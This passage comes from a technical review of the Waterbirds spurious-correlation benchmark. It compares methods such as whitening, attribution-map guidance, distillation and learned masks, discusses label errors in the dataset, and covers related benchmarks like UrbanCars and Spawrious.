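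Izmailov and colleagues obtained a similar 88.2% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. With a larger network, ConvNeXt Large, the score was 94% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. That network had been pretrained on about 22,000 ImageNet categories, which include many of the bird types in Waterbirds. The researchers conclude that Waterbirds should not be the primary measure of how well a method learns features, especially after large-scale pretraining.

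However, pretraining can't fully explain the grey-background result. The bird features may have come from ImageNet, but ImageNet has no "waterbird" or "landbird" output, so the network had to learn from Waterbirds-100 which features go with which label. The network trained only on matched images learned this well enough to score 94% on grey backgrounds.

Last-layer retraining can sometimes work without pretraining. On CelebA, which has many more training images, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained from random parameters from 39.8% to 85.0%. For standard training to learn the intended cue, the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022) requires the part of the label that this cue can't explain to be much smaller than the part the spurious cue can't explain. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found on artificial data that a simpler or more strongly correlated spurious cue slows learning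 of the intended one. Separate parts of the network learned the two cues, and the spurious one remained even after the network had fully learned the other. This fits the finding that both bird and background are recoverable from the features.

### Separating bird and background in newer models

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why a linear classifier on fixed features may give the background too much weight. When a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, logistic regression with a very weak penalty on its weights approaches the solution that separates them with the smallest weights. If the features vary a lot in some direction, a small weight there has a large effect. Let λₖ be the variance in direction k, and vₖ the classifier's weight after rescaling that direction to a variance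 of one. The quantity that the classifier minimises is then

Σ vₖ²/λₖ

A linear classifier needs smaller weights to use feature directions with high variance, which favours the spurious cue if it varies more than the intended one. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling and rotating the features so that every direction has the same variance. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier by 13.5 points without using background labels, and it also improved last-layer retraining.

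Whitening probably can't solve Waterbirds-100. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights for a simplified model with an intended feature, a spurious feature and many irrelevant ones. According to their formulas, the intended feature's contribution divided by the spurious feature's is

(1 + σ² − ρ²)/(ρσ²)

where σ² is the noise in each feature and ρ is the correlation between the two cues in training. With σ² = 0.01 and 95% matched images, ρ is 0.9 and the ratio is about 22. As ρ approaches 1, the ratio also approaches 1, so the two cues end up with equal influence.

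*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tests whether the additivity found in logits also holds for embeddings, the feature vectors that a pretrained image encoder produces. For 300,000 composites of everyday objects and Places scenes, it compares the embedding of the composite with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction. Among encoders of similar size, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, both trained on captioned images. It was 0.72 for an encoder trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2, which is trained on unlabeled images. These differences are hard to interpret because embeddings of natural images occupy a narrow range of directions. An encoder with a narrower range would score higher even if it separated object and background no better.

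Using the additivity to remove the background provides stronger evidence. If an embedding is roughly a bird part plus a background part, averaging the embeddings of one bird over many random scenes should leave the bird part and a constant. The method trains the encoder to map every composite of that bird to this average. On Waterbirds-100, a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings then reached 91.8% accuracy on the worst group, up from 24.5%. An encoder trained on the same composites with ordinary class labels reached 71.4%, so training on varied backgrounds accounts for much of the gain but not all.

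A simpler approach is to find the direction in the embedding that indicates a concept, such as a water background, and subtract it. If h is the embedding and v is a unit vector in that direction, the result is h − (vᵀh)v. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested this on CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, using datasets that included Waterbirds. They measured how much the subtraction harmed classification of images that did not contain the concept. The direction found by a linear support vector machine separated images with and without the concept very well, but removing it still caused some harm. A linear classifier can therefore detect a cue accurately even when the direction it uses also carries other information.

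It is still unclear whether newer encoders make the background a stronger cue. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) left Waterbirds out of its final evaluation of image models because DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer did not seem to pick up the correlation. But in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, a linear classifier on SigLIP 2 scored 67.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds-95 and 21.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds-100. The two papers used different encoders and measures, and the first does not explain its result.

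## Steering a classifier towards the bird or towards the background

In Waterbirds-100, both the bird and the background match the training labels, so a network needs other information to learn which one to use. Model guidance provides it through an extra loss that pushes the network's attribution map, an estimate of how much each pixel contributed to the answer, into or out of a chosen region of the image. The usual test is to choose the bird's region and check whether accuracy on the conflict groups goes up.

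A higher score doesn't prove that the choice of region mattered, because the extra loss could make backgrounds harder to use whichever region is chosen. For example, it might make the network less sensitive to fine texture everywhere, which could harm its recognition of leaves and ripples more than its recognition of a bird's outline.

The reversed setting can separate these explanations. Let d be the preference for the background, as defined earlier. Average accuracy on the two conflict groups is (1 − d)/2 when the bird is the correct answer and (1 + d)/2 when the background is. If a method lowers d by 10 points regardless of which region the experimenter chooses, this average rises by 5 points in the conventional setting and falls by 5 points in the reversed one. The average can rise in both settings only if the method lowers d when the experimenter chooses the bird and raises d when the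 experimenter chooses the background.

### Guidance from a phrase

The method of Petryk and colleagues is called GALS, short for Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification. It has four steps:

1. The experimenter writes prompts that name the relevant object, here "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird".
2. CLIP scores how well each training image matches each prompt. Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, then estimates which parts of the image raised the score, using gradients at CLIP's last convolutional block. This gives a 7 × 7 grid, which the researchers enlarge to the size of the image.
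3. They average the maps for the two prompts and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Call this map Aᵢ for image i.
4. They train a ResNet-50 on the usual labels with an added penalty:

L = −(1/m) · Σ yᵢ · log ŷᵢ + (λ/m) · Σ |(∂y/∂xᵢ) · (1 − Aᵢ)|

The first term is the ordinary classification loss over a batch of m images. In the second, ∂y/∂xᵢ is the input gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The factor 1 − Aᵢ is large where CLIP detected nothing bird-like, so the second term mostly penalizes sensitivity to those pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CLIP and the prompts are needed only before training.

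The gradient penalty comes from an earlier method, Right for the Right Reasons, in which people mark the irrelevant region of each image by hand. Petryk and colleagues also tried using the same CLIP maps to guide the classifier's Grad-CAM map or the attention map of an Attention Branch Network (ABN), but both had lower validation accuracy on Waterbirds-95 than the gradient penalty.

On Waterbirds-100, GALS reached a worst-group accuracy of 56.71%, compared with 41.56% for ABN without guidance and 34.31% for standard training. On Waterbirds-95 it gained only about 3.5 points over standard training, probably because the conflict images there already provide some of the same information.

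The researchers also tested the networks with the pointing game, which a network passes for a given image if the highest point of its attribution map lies on the bird. They made the maps with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the network's output changes.

| Classifier, trained on Waterbirds-100 | Worst-group accuracy | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.31 ± 7.31 | 46.48 |
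| Class weighting | 34.82 ± 6.65 | 26.34 |
| ABN | 41.56 ± 6.76 | 25.96 |
| GALS | 56.71 ± 3.92 | 59.27 |

GALS is best on both measures, but the other methods rank in a different order on each. ABN is more accurate than standard training on the worst group, although its maps peak on the bird much less often.

For the reversed setting, Petryk and colleagues replaced the bird prompts with "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape", each with the same two openings, and combined the six resulting maps by taking the highest value at each pixel. GALS reached a per-group accuracy of 88.97%, 2.22 points above the unguided network, and a worst-group accuracy of 80.22%, 7.32 points above it. Both gains would be expected if the method responds to the chosen phrase.

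The evidence from the reversed setting is weaker. The reversed scores have no error bars, and in the conventional setting the worst-group accuracy of unguided networks varied by 7.31 points between runs, about as much as the reported gain. The two experiments also used different values of λ as well as different prompts, with λ set to 10,000 for birds and 1,000 for backgrounds. As discussed earlier, the validation labels may also have supplied some of the information about the task.

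### Guidance from a few boxes

Rao and colleagues avoided this problem by using only matched images for validation. They also kept λ the same in both settings. For guidance, they used bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the bird, on a random 1% of the training images, or about 48 pictures. The target region M is the inside of the box in the conventional setting and everything outside it in the reversed setting.

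The total loss is the classification loss plus λ times a localisation loss. Let A⁺ be the positive part of the attribution map for the correct class. The Energy loss uses the fraction of positive attribution that falls in the target region:

L_Energy = −Σ M·A⁺ / Σ A⁺

Both sums run over all pixels, and M is 1 inside the target region and 0 elsewhere. The L1 loss first divides the map by its highest value, giving Â⁺, and then compares it with the target pixel by pixel:

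L_L1 = (1/HW) · Σ |M − Â⁺|

where H and W are the height and width of the image. Suppose all the positive attribution lies on a gull's head. The Energy loss is then as low as it can be, because the head is inside the box. The L1 loss is still high, because it is lowest when attribution is spread evenly over the entire box.

Rao and colleagues used a different attribution method for each type of network. For the ordinary ResNet-50, they multiplied each pixel by its input gradient. For the 𝒳-DNN, they used integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. For B-cos, they used the pixel contributions the network itself provides. They applied the losses to attribution maps over either the input pixels or the network's last convolutional layer.

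The table shows part of the results. Guided scores are averages over four runs (two random seeds and two sets of boxes), and unguided scores are averages over two runs.

| Network and guidance | G2, conv. | G3, conv. | Overall, conv. | G2, reversed | G3, reversed | Overall, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, none | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 | 62.8 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| B-cos, Energy at input | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
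| B-cos, L1 at input | 37.0 | 51.1 | 69.5 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 82.2 |
| ResNet-50, none | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 | 60.4 | 46.3 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-50, Energy at input | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 | 50.7 | 52.4 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-50, L1 at input | 46.1 | 51.1 | 73.1 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-50, Energy at last layer | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 | 59.4 | 56.5 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-50, L1 at last layer | 57.1 | 55.4 | 77.8 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 77.1 |

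The paper's main text presents the B-cos results. The Energy loss raised accuracy on G3, which Rao and colleagues call the worst group, from 43.4% to 56.1% in the conventional setting and from 56.6% to 62.8% in the reversed one. But accuracy in the conventional setting was lowest on G2, landbirds on water, where it rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%.

The two gains differ because the guided network also predicts "waterbird" more often on conflict images. Its bias towards the background fell by 15.9 points, which adds about 8 points to both G2 and G3. Its bias towards "waterbird" grew by 9.5 points, which adds almost 5 points to G3 and subtracts the same amount from G2. So more than a third of the 12.7-point gain on G3 comes from the increased bias towards "waterbird".

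In the conventional setting, guiding the ordinary ResNet-50 at its last layer with the Energy loss raised its lowest group accuracy from 39.6% to 56.1%, close to the 56.71% that GALS reached with a map for every training image.

### When the chosen region makes no difference

The two guided versions of a network share their training images and labels, and the validation images can't favour either task. Comparing their preferences for the background therefore isolates the effect of the chosen region. The next table gives these preferences in percentage points, calculated from the published group accuracies. A negative value means the network follows the bird more often than the background. The last column is the preference under background guidance minus the preference under bird guidance, so it should be positive.

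| Network and guided layer | Loss | No guidance | Guided to bird | Guided to background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | Energy | 19.4 | 3.5 | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| B-cos, input | L1 | 19.4 | 11.9 | 26.5 | 14.6 |
| B-cos, last | Energy | 19.4 | 5.9 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| B-cos, last | L1 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 26.1 | 9.8 |
| 𝒳-DNN, input | Energy | 21.6 | 3.8 | 31.5 | 27.7 |
| 𝒳-DNN, input | L1 | 21.6 | 17.8 | 22.7 | 4.9 |
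| 𝒳-DNN, last | Energy | 21.6 | 3.3 | 27.6 | 24.3 |
| 𝒳-DNN, last | L1 | 21.6 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50, input | Energy | 6.7 | 9.7 | 3.1 | −6.6 |
| ResNet-50, input | L1 | 6.7 | 2.8 | −2.3 | −5.1 |
| ResNet-50, last | Energy | 6.7 | −16.8 | 15.9 | 32.7 |
| ResNet-50, last | L1 | 6.7 | −12.5 | 7.9 | 20.4 |

Ten of the twelve pairs moved in the intended direction, and the Energy loss had the larger effect in every successful case. The B-cos and 𝒳-DNN networks guided to the bird still followed the background slightly more often than the bird. Only the ordinary ResNet-50, guided at its last layer, came to follow the bird in most conflict images.

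Guiding the ordinary ResNet-50 at its input failed. With the L1 loss, the model's preference for the background fell whether it was guided towards the bird or the background. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 73.1% in the conventional setting but fell from 78.1% to 73.7% in the reversed setting, so the conventional result alone would have been misleading. With the Energy loss, the preference shifted slightly away from the intended region in both settings, and accuracy in the reversed setting fell to 75.1%. Accuracy on G2 in these reversed runs varied by more than seven points, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

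In experiments on ordinary photographs, Rao and colleagues found that input-level maps from ordinary networks are noisy and suggested that this makes them hard to optimise. Noise may be part of the reason here too, but it can't be all of it, because they also describe the 𝒳-DNN's input-level maps as noisy, and guiding those with the Energy loss worked.

Overall accuracy rose in 19 of the 24 guided configurations. Four of the five drops were in the reversed setting, so evaluating only on bird labels would have missed most of them.

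### Boxes that also contain background

A bounding box around a bird always includes some background. In the conventional setting, this makes the guidance ambiguous, because a network could minimize the Energy loss by relying only on the strip of lake between a duck and the edge of its box.

The more serious problem with the L1 loss is that it favours equal attribution for every pixel in the box, including those that show background. Rao and colleagues measured this on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, some of which have exact object outlines. Within the boxes, the Energy loss concentrated more of the attribution on the object than the L1 loss did. When the researchers enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, networks guided by the Energy loss hardly changed, while those guided by the L1 loss became markedly worse at placing attribution within the original boxes.

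On Waterbirds, guidance towards the bird changed the preference more than guidance towards the background did in all five successful pairs with the Energy loss. One might expect the opposite, because the allowed region in the reversed setting contains no bird if the box is accurate, which should make the guidance clearer. One possible reason for the result is that the area outside the box usually covers most of the image. An unguided map may already place much of its attribution there, leaving the loss less to change.

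### Copying a guided teacher

Guidance can also come from another network. In knowledge distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student also learns its teacher's reliance on the bird. Their teacher was one of the ordinary ResNet-50s that Rao and colleagues had guided towards the bird.

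Ordinary distillation has a weakness on Waterbirds-100. The student only sees matched images, where a teacher that uses the bird and a student that uses the background can give the same answer. The teacher's probabilities may reveal a little more, for instance if it is less confident about a half-hidden bird, but they say nothing directly about where the evidence lies. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore added a second term that compares attribution maps:

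L = τ² · KL(p_T ‖ p_S) + λ · (1 − cos(E_T, E_S))

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities p_S are from the teacher's p_T, after a temperature τ has softened both. The second term compares the two networks' Grad-CAM maps, E_T and E_S, for the class the teacher predicts, and is zero when the maps have the same pattern. The student needs no boxes or phrases of its own, because the location information comes from the teacher.

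The table shows how four kinds of student performed on the conflict images. Agreement is the share of images on which the student and teacher predict the same class.

| Student | Accuracy, ordinary distillation | Accuracy, maps matched too | Agreement, ordinary | Agreement, maps matched too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
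| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 68.6 |

Matching the maps raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points for every student. The teacher was right on only 61.2% of conflict images, so a perfect copy of it would score the same. The students score well below that and still follow the background in more than 60% of conflict images.

The agreement figures are less impressive than they look because they include shared mistakes. With two classes, the accuracies and the agreement determine how often both networks are right. For the ConvNeXt student under ordinary distillation, teacher and student were both right on about 19% of conflict images and both wrong on 37%. Matching the maps raised the share both got right to about 29% and left the share both got wrong almost unchanged, so the additional agreement came almost entirely from correct answers.

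The comparison slightly favours the new method. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on a validation set that included conflict images. In their main Waterbirds experiment, with a ResNet-18 student, they tried two settings for ordinary distillation and eight for the version with maps. Trying more settings gives more chances to find one that happens to suit the conflict images, but this is unlikely to explain gains of over ten points in four architectures.

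All their Waterbirds teachers were guided towards the bird, so the results don't show whether a student can copy a preference for the background equally well. The background-guided networks of Rao and colleagues would be suitable teachers for testing this.

### Learned masks without an instruction

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, tried to steer networks towards the relevant object with nothing but class labels. AIM is an image classifier with built-in masks. A standard network first processes the image in several stages, from fine detail to coarse, more abstract features. A second pathway then goes back from the coarse stages to the finer ones. At each stage ℓ, a small added network predicts a mask B_ℓ of zeros and ones, which deletes the features at some locations:

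O_ℓ = T_ℓ(S_ℓ) ⊙ B_ℓ

Here S_ℓ are the original features, T_ℓ adjusts them so that the stages can be combined, and ⊙ is multiplication at each location. AIM adds up the remaining features and classifies the image from the sum. Each stage also has its own classification loss, which trains its mask.

For Waterbirds, the training loss includes a penalty (r − τ)², where r is the share of locations that a mask keeps and τ is a target share. The target starts at 100% and falls during training to 25% or 35%, so the network must gradually use less of the image.

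A standard ConvNeXt-tiny had a worst-group accuracy of 39.6% on Waterbirds-100, and the variants raised it to between 73.6% and 78.1%. The best variant also raised overall accuracy from 71.2% to 89.1%. These scores are well above those of GALS and the box-guided networks, but they come from a different architecture and training procedure.

The gain largely disappeared with other networks. With a ResNet-50, one variant rose from 41.3% to 52.2%, but with a spread of nine points between runs, while the other fell slightly to 40.1%. With a ResNet-101, both variants gained about two points, less than the unmodified network's spread.

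Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network forced to select a few regions will select those that generalise best. The network can't learn which those are from the Waterbirds-100 labels, because a patch of forest covering a quarter of the image would be enough to classify every training landbird. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, offers a clue to where the preference for the bird comes from. It was 0.000007 for the ConvNeXt in AIM, compared with 0.001 for the ResNets, because training did not converge otherwise. Such small steps may have preserved more of what the network had learned about objects from ImageNet.

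Alshami and colleagues did not test AIM in the reversed setting, but the scoring identity derived earlier puts an upper limit on its accuracy there. AIM has no input for choosing the task, so the same trained network would have to do both. Its worst-group accuracy of 78.1% at naming birds means at most 21.9% at naming backgrounds, and its overall accuracy of 89.1% means at most 60.9%. AIM would therefore fail the reversed test. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to classify objects, but it means that AIM has a built-in bias towards the bird and can't be steered towards the background.

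### Attribution maps as evidence

Several results suggest that improved attribution maps are weak evidence that a network uses the right feature. Guidance methods optimise these maps, and papers often present the improved maps as such evidence.

Alshami and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to measure the share of positive attribution that falls on the bird. Their results show that AIM can raise worst-group accuracy without raising this share. On Waterbirds-100, the unmodified ConvNeXt and one AIM variant both scored 57.2%, but worst-group accuracy was 39.6% for the unmodified network and 77.1% for the variant. On Waterbirds-95, a variant whose masks kept 35% of locations had a lower map score than the unmodified network, 45.8% against 63.5%, but its worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher.

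Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) found the reverse on Waterbirds-95 in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*. They compared a penalty on input gradients outside the bird, similar to the one in GALS, with two ways of making new training images. One removes the bird, fills the hole with a generative model, and penalises the network for still giving the original label. The other keeps the bird and replaces the background with random noise. The map score in the table measures how well the attribution map identifies the bird's pixels, and both columns show results on conflict images.

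| Training | Map score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.8 | 76.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 10 | 55.0 | 77.6 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1,000 | 57.7 | 72.4 |
| Bird removed and filled in | 48.4 | 85.6 |
| Both kinds of new image, plus penalty | 50.2 | 90.6 |

The strongest penalty produced the best maps and the lowest accuracy. Removing the bird left the map score almost unchanged but raised accuracy by 9.5 points. Across all the networks Chang and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, the map score explained only 8% of the variation in accuracy on conflict images.

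A network can still rely on the background when its attribution map looks good. An input gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a pixel, so a network can have small gradients in the background and still change its prediction when a forest replaces a lake. Training can therefore lower the penalty without removing the reliance. The losses of Rao and colleagues also don't count negative attribution, so a network can still use the background as evidence against a class.

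In deeper layers, it is also hard to tell which part of the image a feature describes. Each position in the last layer of a ResNet-50 combines information from a large part of the image, so a position over the bird can also carry information about the water around it. The features that AIM keeps can mix bird and background in the same way, although Alshami and colleagues describe what remains visible after masking as the direct cause of the answer.

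Even an exact breakdown of the output into pixel contributions isn't enough to establish whether a classifier relies on the bird or the background. In a B-cos network, a pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by a weight, and the contributions account for the class score. But the weights depend on the entire image, so a different background could change the weight on a bird pixel, and the contribution map for the original image would not show this.

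People's judgments of the maps have the same limitation. Alshami and colleagues showed 107 participants pairs of maps for Waterbirds-100 images, and the participants chose AIM's map as more clearly focused on the main object in 70.7% of 2,675 comparisons. That is good evidence about how the maps look, but the participants could not see what the network would do with a different background.

Accuracy on the conflict groups is more direct evidence than maps because the experimenter has changed the background. Maps can help show what may have gone wrong in a particular image. For example, Rao and colleagues found that in some of the guided networks' errors, the map was still concentrated on the wrong cue.

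### Who decides which region matters

Every steerable method here needs someone who knows which region of the image is relevant. That person writes a phrase for GALS, and for the method of Rao and colleagues they draw boxes and decide whether the relevant region is inside or outside them. A distilled student gets this information from a teacher that someone has already guided.

Petryk and colleagues argue that this is a modest requirement. A person who sets up a bird classifier knows that the task is about birds, even if they don't suspect that the backgrounds are biased. Methods such as group DRO instead require someone to identify the spurious cue and label it.

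The phrase helps only if CLIP can locate what it describes. Petryk and colleagues show Waterbirds images in which CLIP's map misses the bird, and the guided classifier then tends to miss it too. They expect similar problems with more complicated descriptions, such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table".

Guiding a classifier by region also requires the two cues to occupy different pixels. Waterbirds meets this condition by construction. Petryk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that estimates a person's age from a photograph but relies on race. Both cues are in the same face, so no box or attention map could separate them.

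## What the test leaves out and how it applies to current models

Waterbirds images look artificial because the bird has a sharp cut-out edge, its lighting rarely matches the scene, and a wren can take up as much of the picture as a pelican. Matched and conflict images share these flaws, so errors that affect some groups more than others are a bigger concern.

### Wrong labels and extra birds

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, report two kinds of error in Waterbirds. Some Places photographs already contain birds, so a composite can show a landbird and a waterbird together. Some landbirds are also labeled "waterbird" because of similarities between species' names. The researchers removed the images with extra birds by hand, corrected the labels and published the new version. Their description of these corrections doesn't include how many images or species they changed.

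The group sizes suggest which species have the wrong label. The list of waterbirds includes "tern", which also appears in "Western" and "Eastern". CUB's Western Meadowlark, Western Wood Pewee and Eastern Towhee are landbirds, but a program that searched for "tern" anywhere in a name would label all three as waterbirds.

CUB has 43 species that belong to the listed kinds, and its training split has 30 photographs of nearly every species. If only those 43 were labelled as waterbirds, the Waterbirds training and validation sets would together contain about 1,290 waterbirds. Three extra species would bring the total to about 1,380. The actual total is 1,379, which suggests that three extra species were included.

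At most 90 of the 1,284 test waterbirds (7%) belong to these three species. A network trained on Waterbirds can learn to call a towhee a waterbird, because the training labels contain the same mistake. A towhee in a forest is still a hard case, since both the scene and the bird's real type suggest "landbird". Such images belong to G3 and probably lower its accuracy a little. The mistake matters more for a model not trained on Waterbirds, which would score only about 93% on the waterbird groups even if it identified every bird correctly.

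The class definitions add to this problem. Kingfishers and waterthrushes count as landbirds because they are not on the list of waterbirds, although many of them live beside water.

After the corrections, standard training reached 80.8% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60% on the original images, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attribute the increase to the corrections. But they took the 60% from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the training, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on the original images by tuning the settings. Different settings could explain the whole increase.

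The main finding still holds on the corrected images, where Group DRO scored 89.3%, 8.5 points above standard training. Newer work doesn't always use the corrected version. For example, Roder and Schweighofer's training set still has the original group sizes.

CUB also contains wrong species labels. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* describes CUB++, a corrected version from 2020 that leaves out 119 of the 11,788 photographs (1%) because their correct species is not one of the 200 in CUB. Many species errors don't affect Waterbirds, since a gull labeled as the wrong species of gull still counts as a waterbird.

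Some backgrounds are also hard to classify. For example, a photograph of a lake may show mostly the trees along its shore. But Kirichenko and colleagues' networks correctly classified about 95% of backgrounds shown without birds, so unclear backgrounds can explain only a few percentage points of error. Unclear backgrounds matter most in the reversed setting, where the background determines the correct label.

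### How much depends on the size of the bird

The artificial scale is a more serious limitation. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs as rectangles and filled in the holes. They then pasted each object at several sizes onto either its own background or a random one. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with the object in the centre:

| Share of the image the object covers | Own background | Random background |
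|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% |

Changing the background reduced the network's correct answers by more than three quarters with the smallest objects and by less than a third with the largest. Objects in ordinary ImageNet photographs cover about half the image on average, so even the largest pasted objects were comparatively small.

This agrees with what Hermann and colleagues found when they enlarged the birds in Waterbirds images. It is still fair to compare networks on the same images, but "this network relies on backgrounds" is too general a conclusion.

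A model that performs better on ordinary photographs does not necessarily rely less on the background. A ResNet-50 trained with more augmentation scored four points higher on ordinary ImageNet images than the version trained with less, but ten points lower, at 36.4%, on the largest objects placed in a corner of a random background.

### When there is a second spurious cue

Waterbirds has one spurious cue with two values. Real photographs often contain several such cues, and a network that stops using one may rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to test this. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background, and another object on the right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck.

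In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country backgrounds, such as country roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. Background and object vary independently within each class, so both match the car in 90.25% of images, exactly one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%.

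The table shows accuracy on images that follow the training proportions and how many points accuracy drops when one or both cues don't match the car. Group DRO appears three times because it needs labels for the spurious cues, and the researchers varied which labels they gave it.

| Training | Accuracy, training proportions | Drop, background doesn't match | Drop, object doesn't match | Drop, neither matches |
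|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When group DRO had only background labels, it reduced the drop for unusual backgrounds to 4.2 points but more than doubled the drop for unusual objects. With only object labels, the opposite happened. This is probably because balancing the background groups leaves the other object as good a predictor as before.

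Suppressing one cue still helped in the hardest case, when neither cue matched. With background labels alone, the drop was 56.5 points instead of about 69, so the second cue offset only part of the gain.

The standard network's errors are also consistent with it adding up evidence from different parts of the image. It usually classified the car correctly when one cue was misleading, but when both were, its accuracy fell to 28.4%, far lower than the two separate drops would suggest.

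Li and colleagues also scored one network's answers separately against the car, the background and the object, which extends the idea behind the reversed setting to three cues. After one pass over the data, the answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. This explains why the results of Just Train Twice depended on when its first network stopped training. Stopping after one pass reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, while stopping after two increased reliance on the background and reduced it on the object.

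Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds or swapped objects. Another classifier estimates which alteration an image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The method did well on both cues, but using it requires knowing both cues in advance.

A high Waterbirds score shows that a method can handle a known background cue, but not how it would handle a cue nobody has labelled.

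Spurious cues can also overlap the object, as in the earlier example of age and race in a face. Many ImageNet training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese across the middle. When Li and colleagues added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

### When classes and backgrounds trade places

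In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) object that Waterbirds has become too easy, since group DRO already reached 90.5% on the 95% version. They also wanted more than two classes and more natural-looking images. Their dataset contains 152,064 AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. They used a captioning model to find and discard pictures without a visible dog.

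The harder half of the benchmark links pairs of breeds with pairs of backgrounds. In one version, every bulldog and dachshund in the training images is on a beach or in snow, and every labrador and corgi is on a mountain or in a desert. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds.

As in Waterbirds-100, no training image breaks the pattern, but here the test set contains only conflict images. A network that chose between the pairs by background would get every test image wrong. Having four classes also makes the errors more informative, because calling a bulldog a dachshund confuses two breeds from the same pair, while calling it a labrador is the error the new background would suggest.

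On this version, a ResNet-50 with standard training scored 58.7%, and the best of the six methods that Lynch and colleagues tested scored 68.9%. On new images that followed the training pattern, all the methods scored 98% or 99%.

Roder and Schweighofer tested many of the same methods on Waterbirds, Spawrious and their own Spurious Vehicles, a set of generated images in which the pairings of vehicle types and settings are swapped in the same way. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds column shows results for training without conflict images, and the Spawrious column shows results for the version labelled hardest in the published code.

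| Method | Waterbirds-100 | Spawrious | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 33.4% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 15.1% | 39.1% | 9.2% |
| Group DRO | 27.6% | 47.1% | 4.8% |
| Chang and colleagues | 79.1% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 92.2% | 64.3% | 87.2% |

The two methods that use the object's location to make new training images score far higher than the others on all three datasets. AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer's background-swapping method, leads the other by 13 points on Waterbirds, but the two are too close to rank on the other datasets. AutoBackSwap also scores 28 points lower on Spawrious than on Waterbirds, so its 92.2% on Waterbirds is a poor guide to how well it will do elsewhere.

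### Does the best method on Waterbirds win elsewhere?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, studied this question more broadly, using the 95% version. They first compared published results for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining ranked best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++, a set of natural photographs grouped by context. Across all the methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

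Different datasets may disagree because they measure different problems, so the researchers also estimated how much of each task's difficulty comes from the spurious cue:

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted network) / P(worst-group labels | standard network) ]

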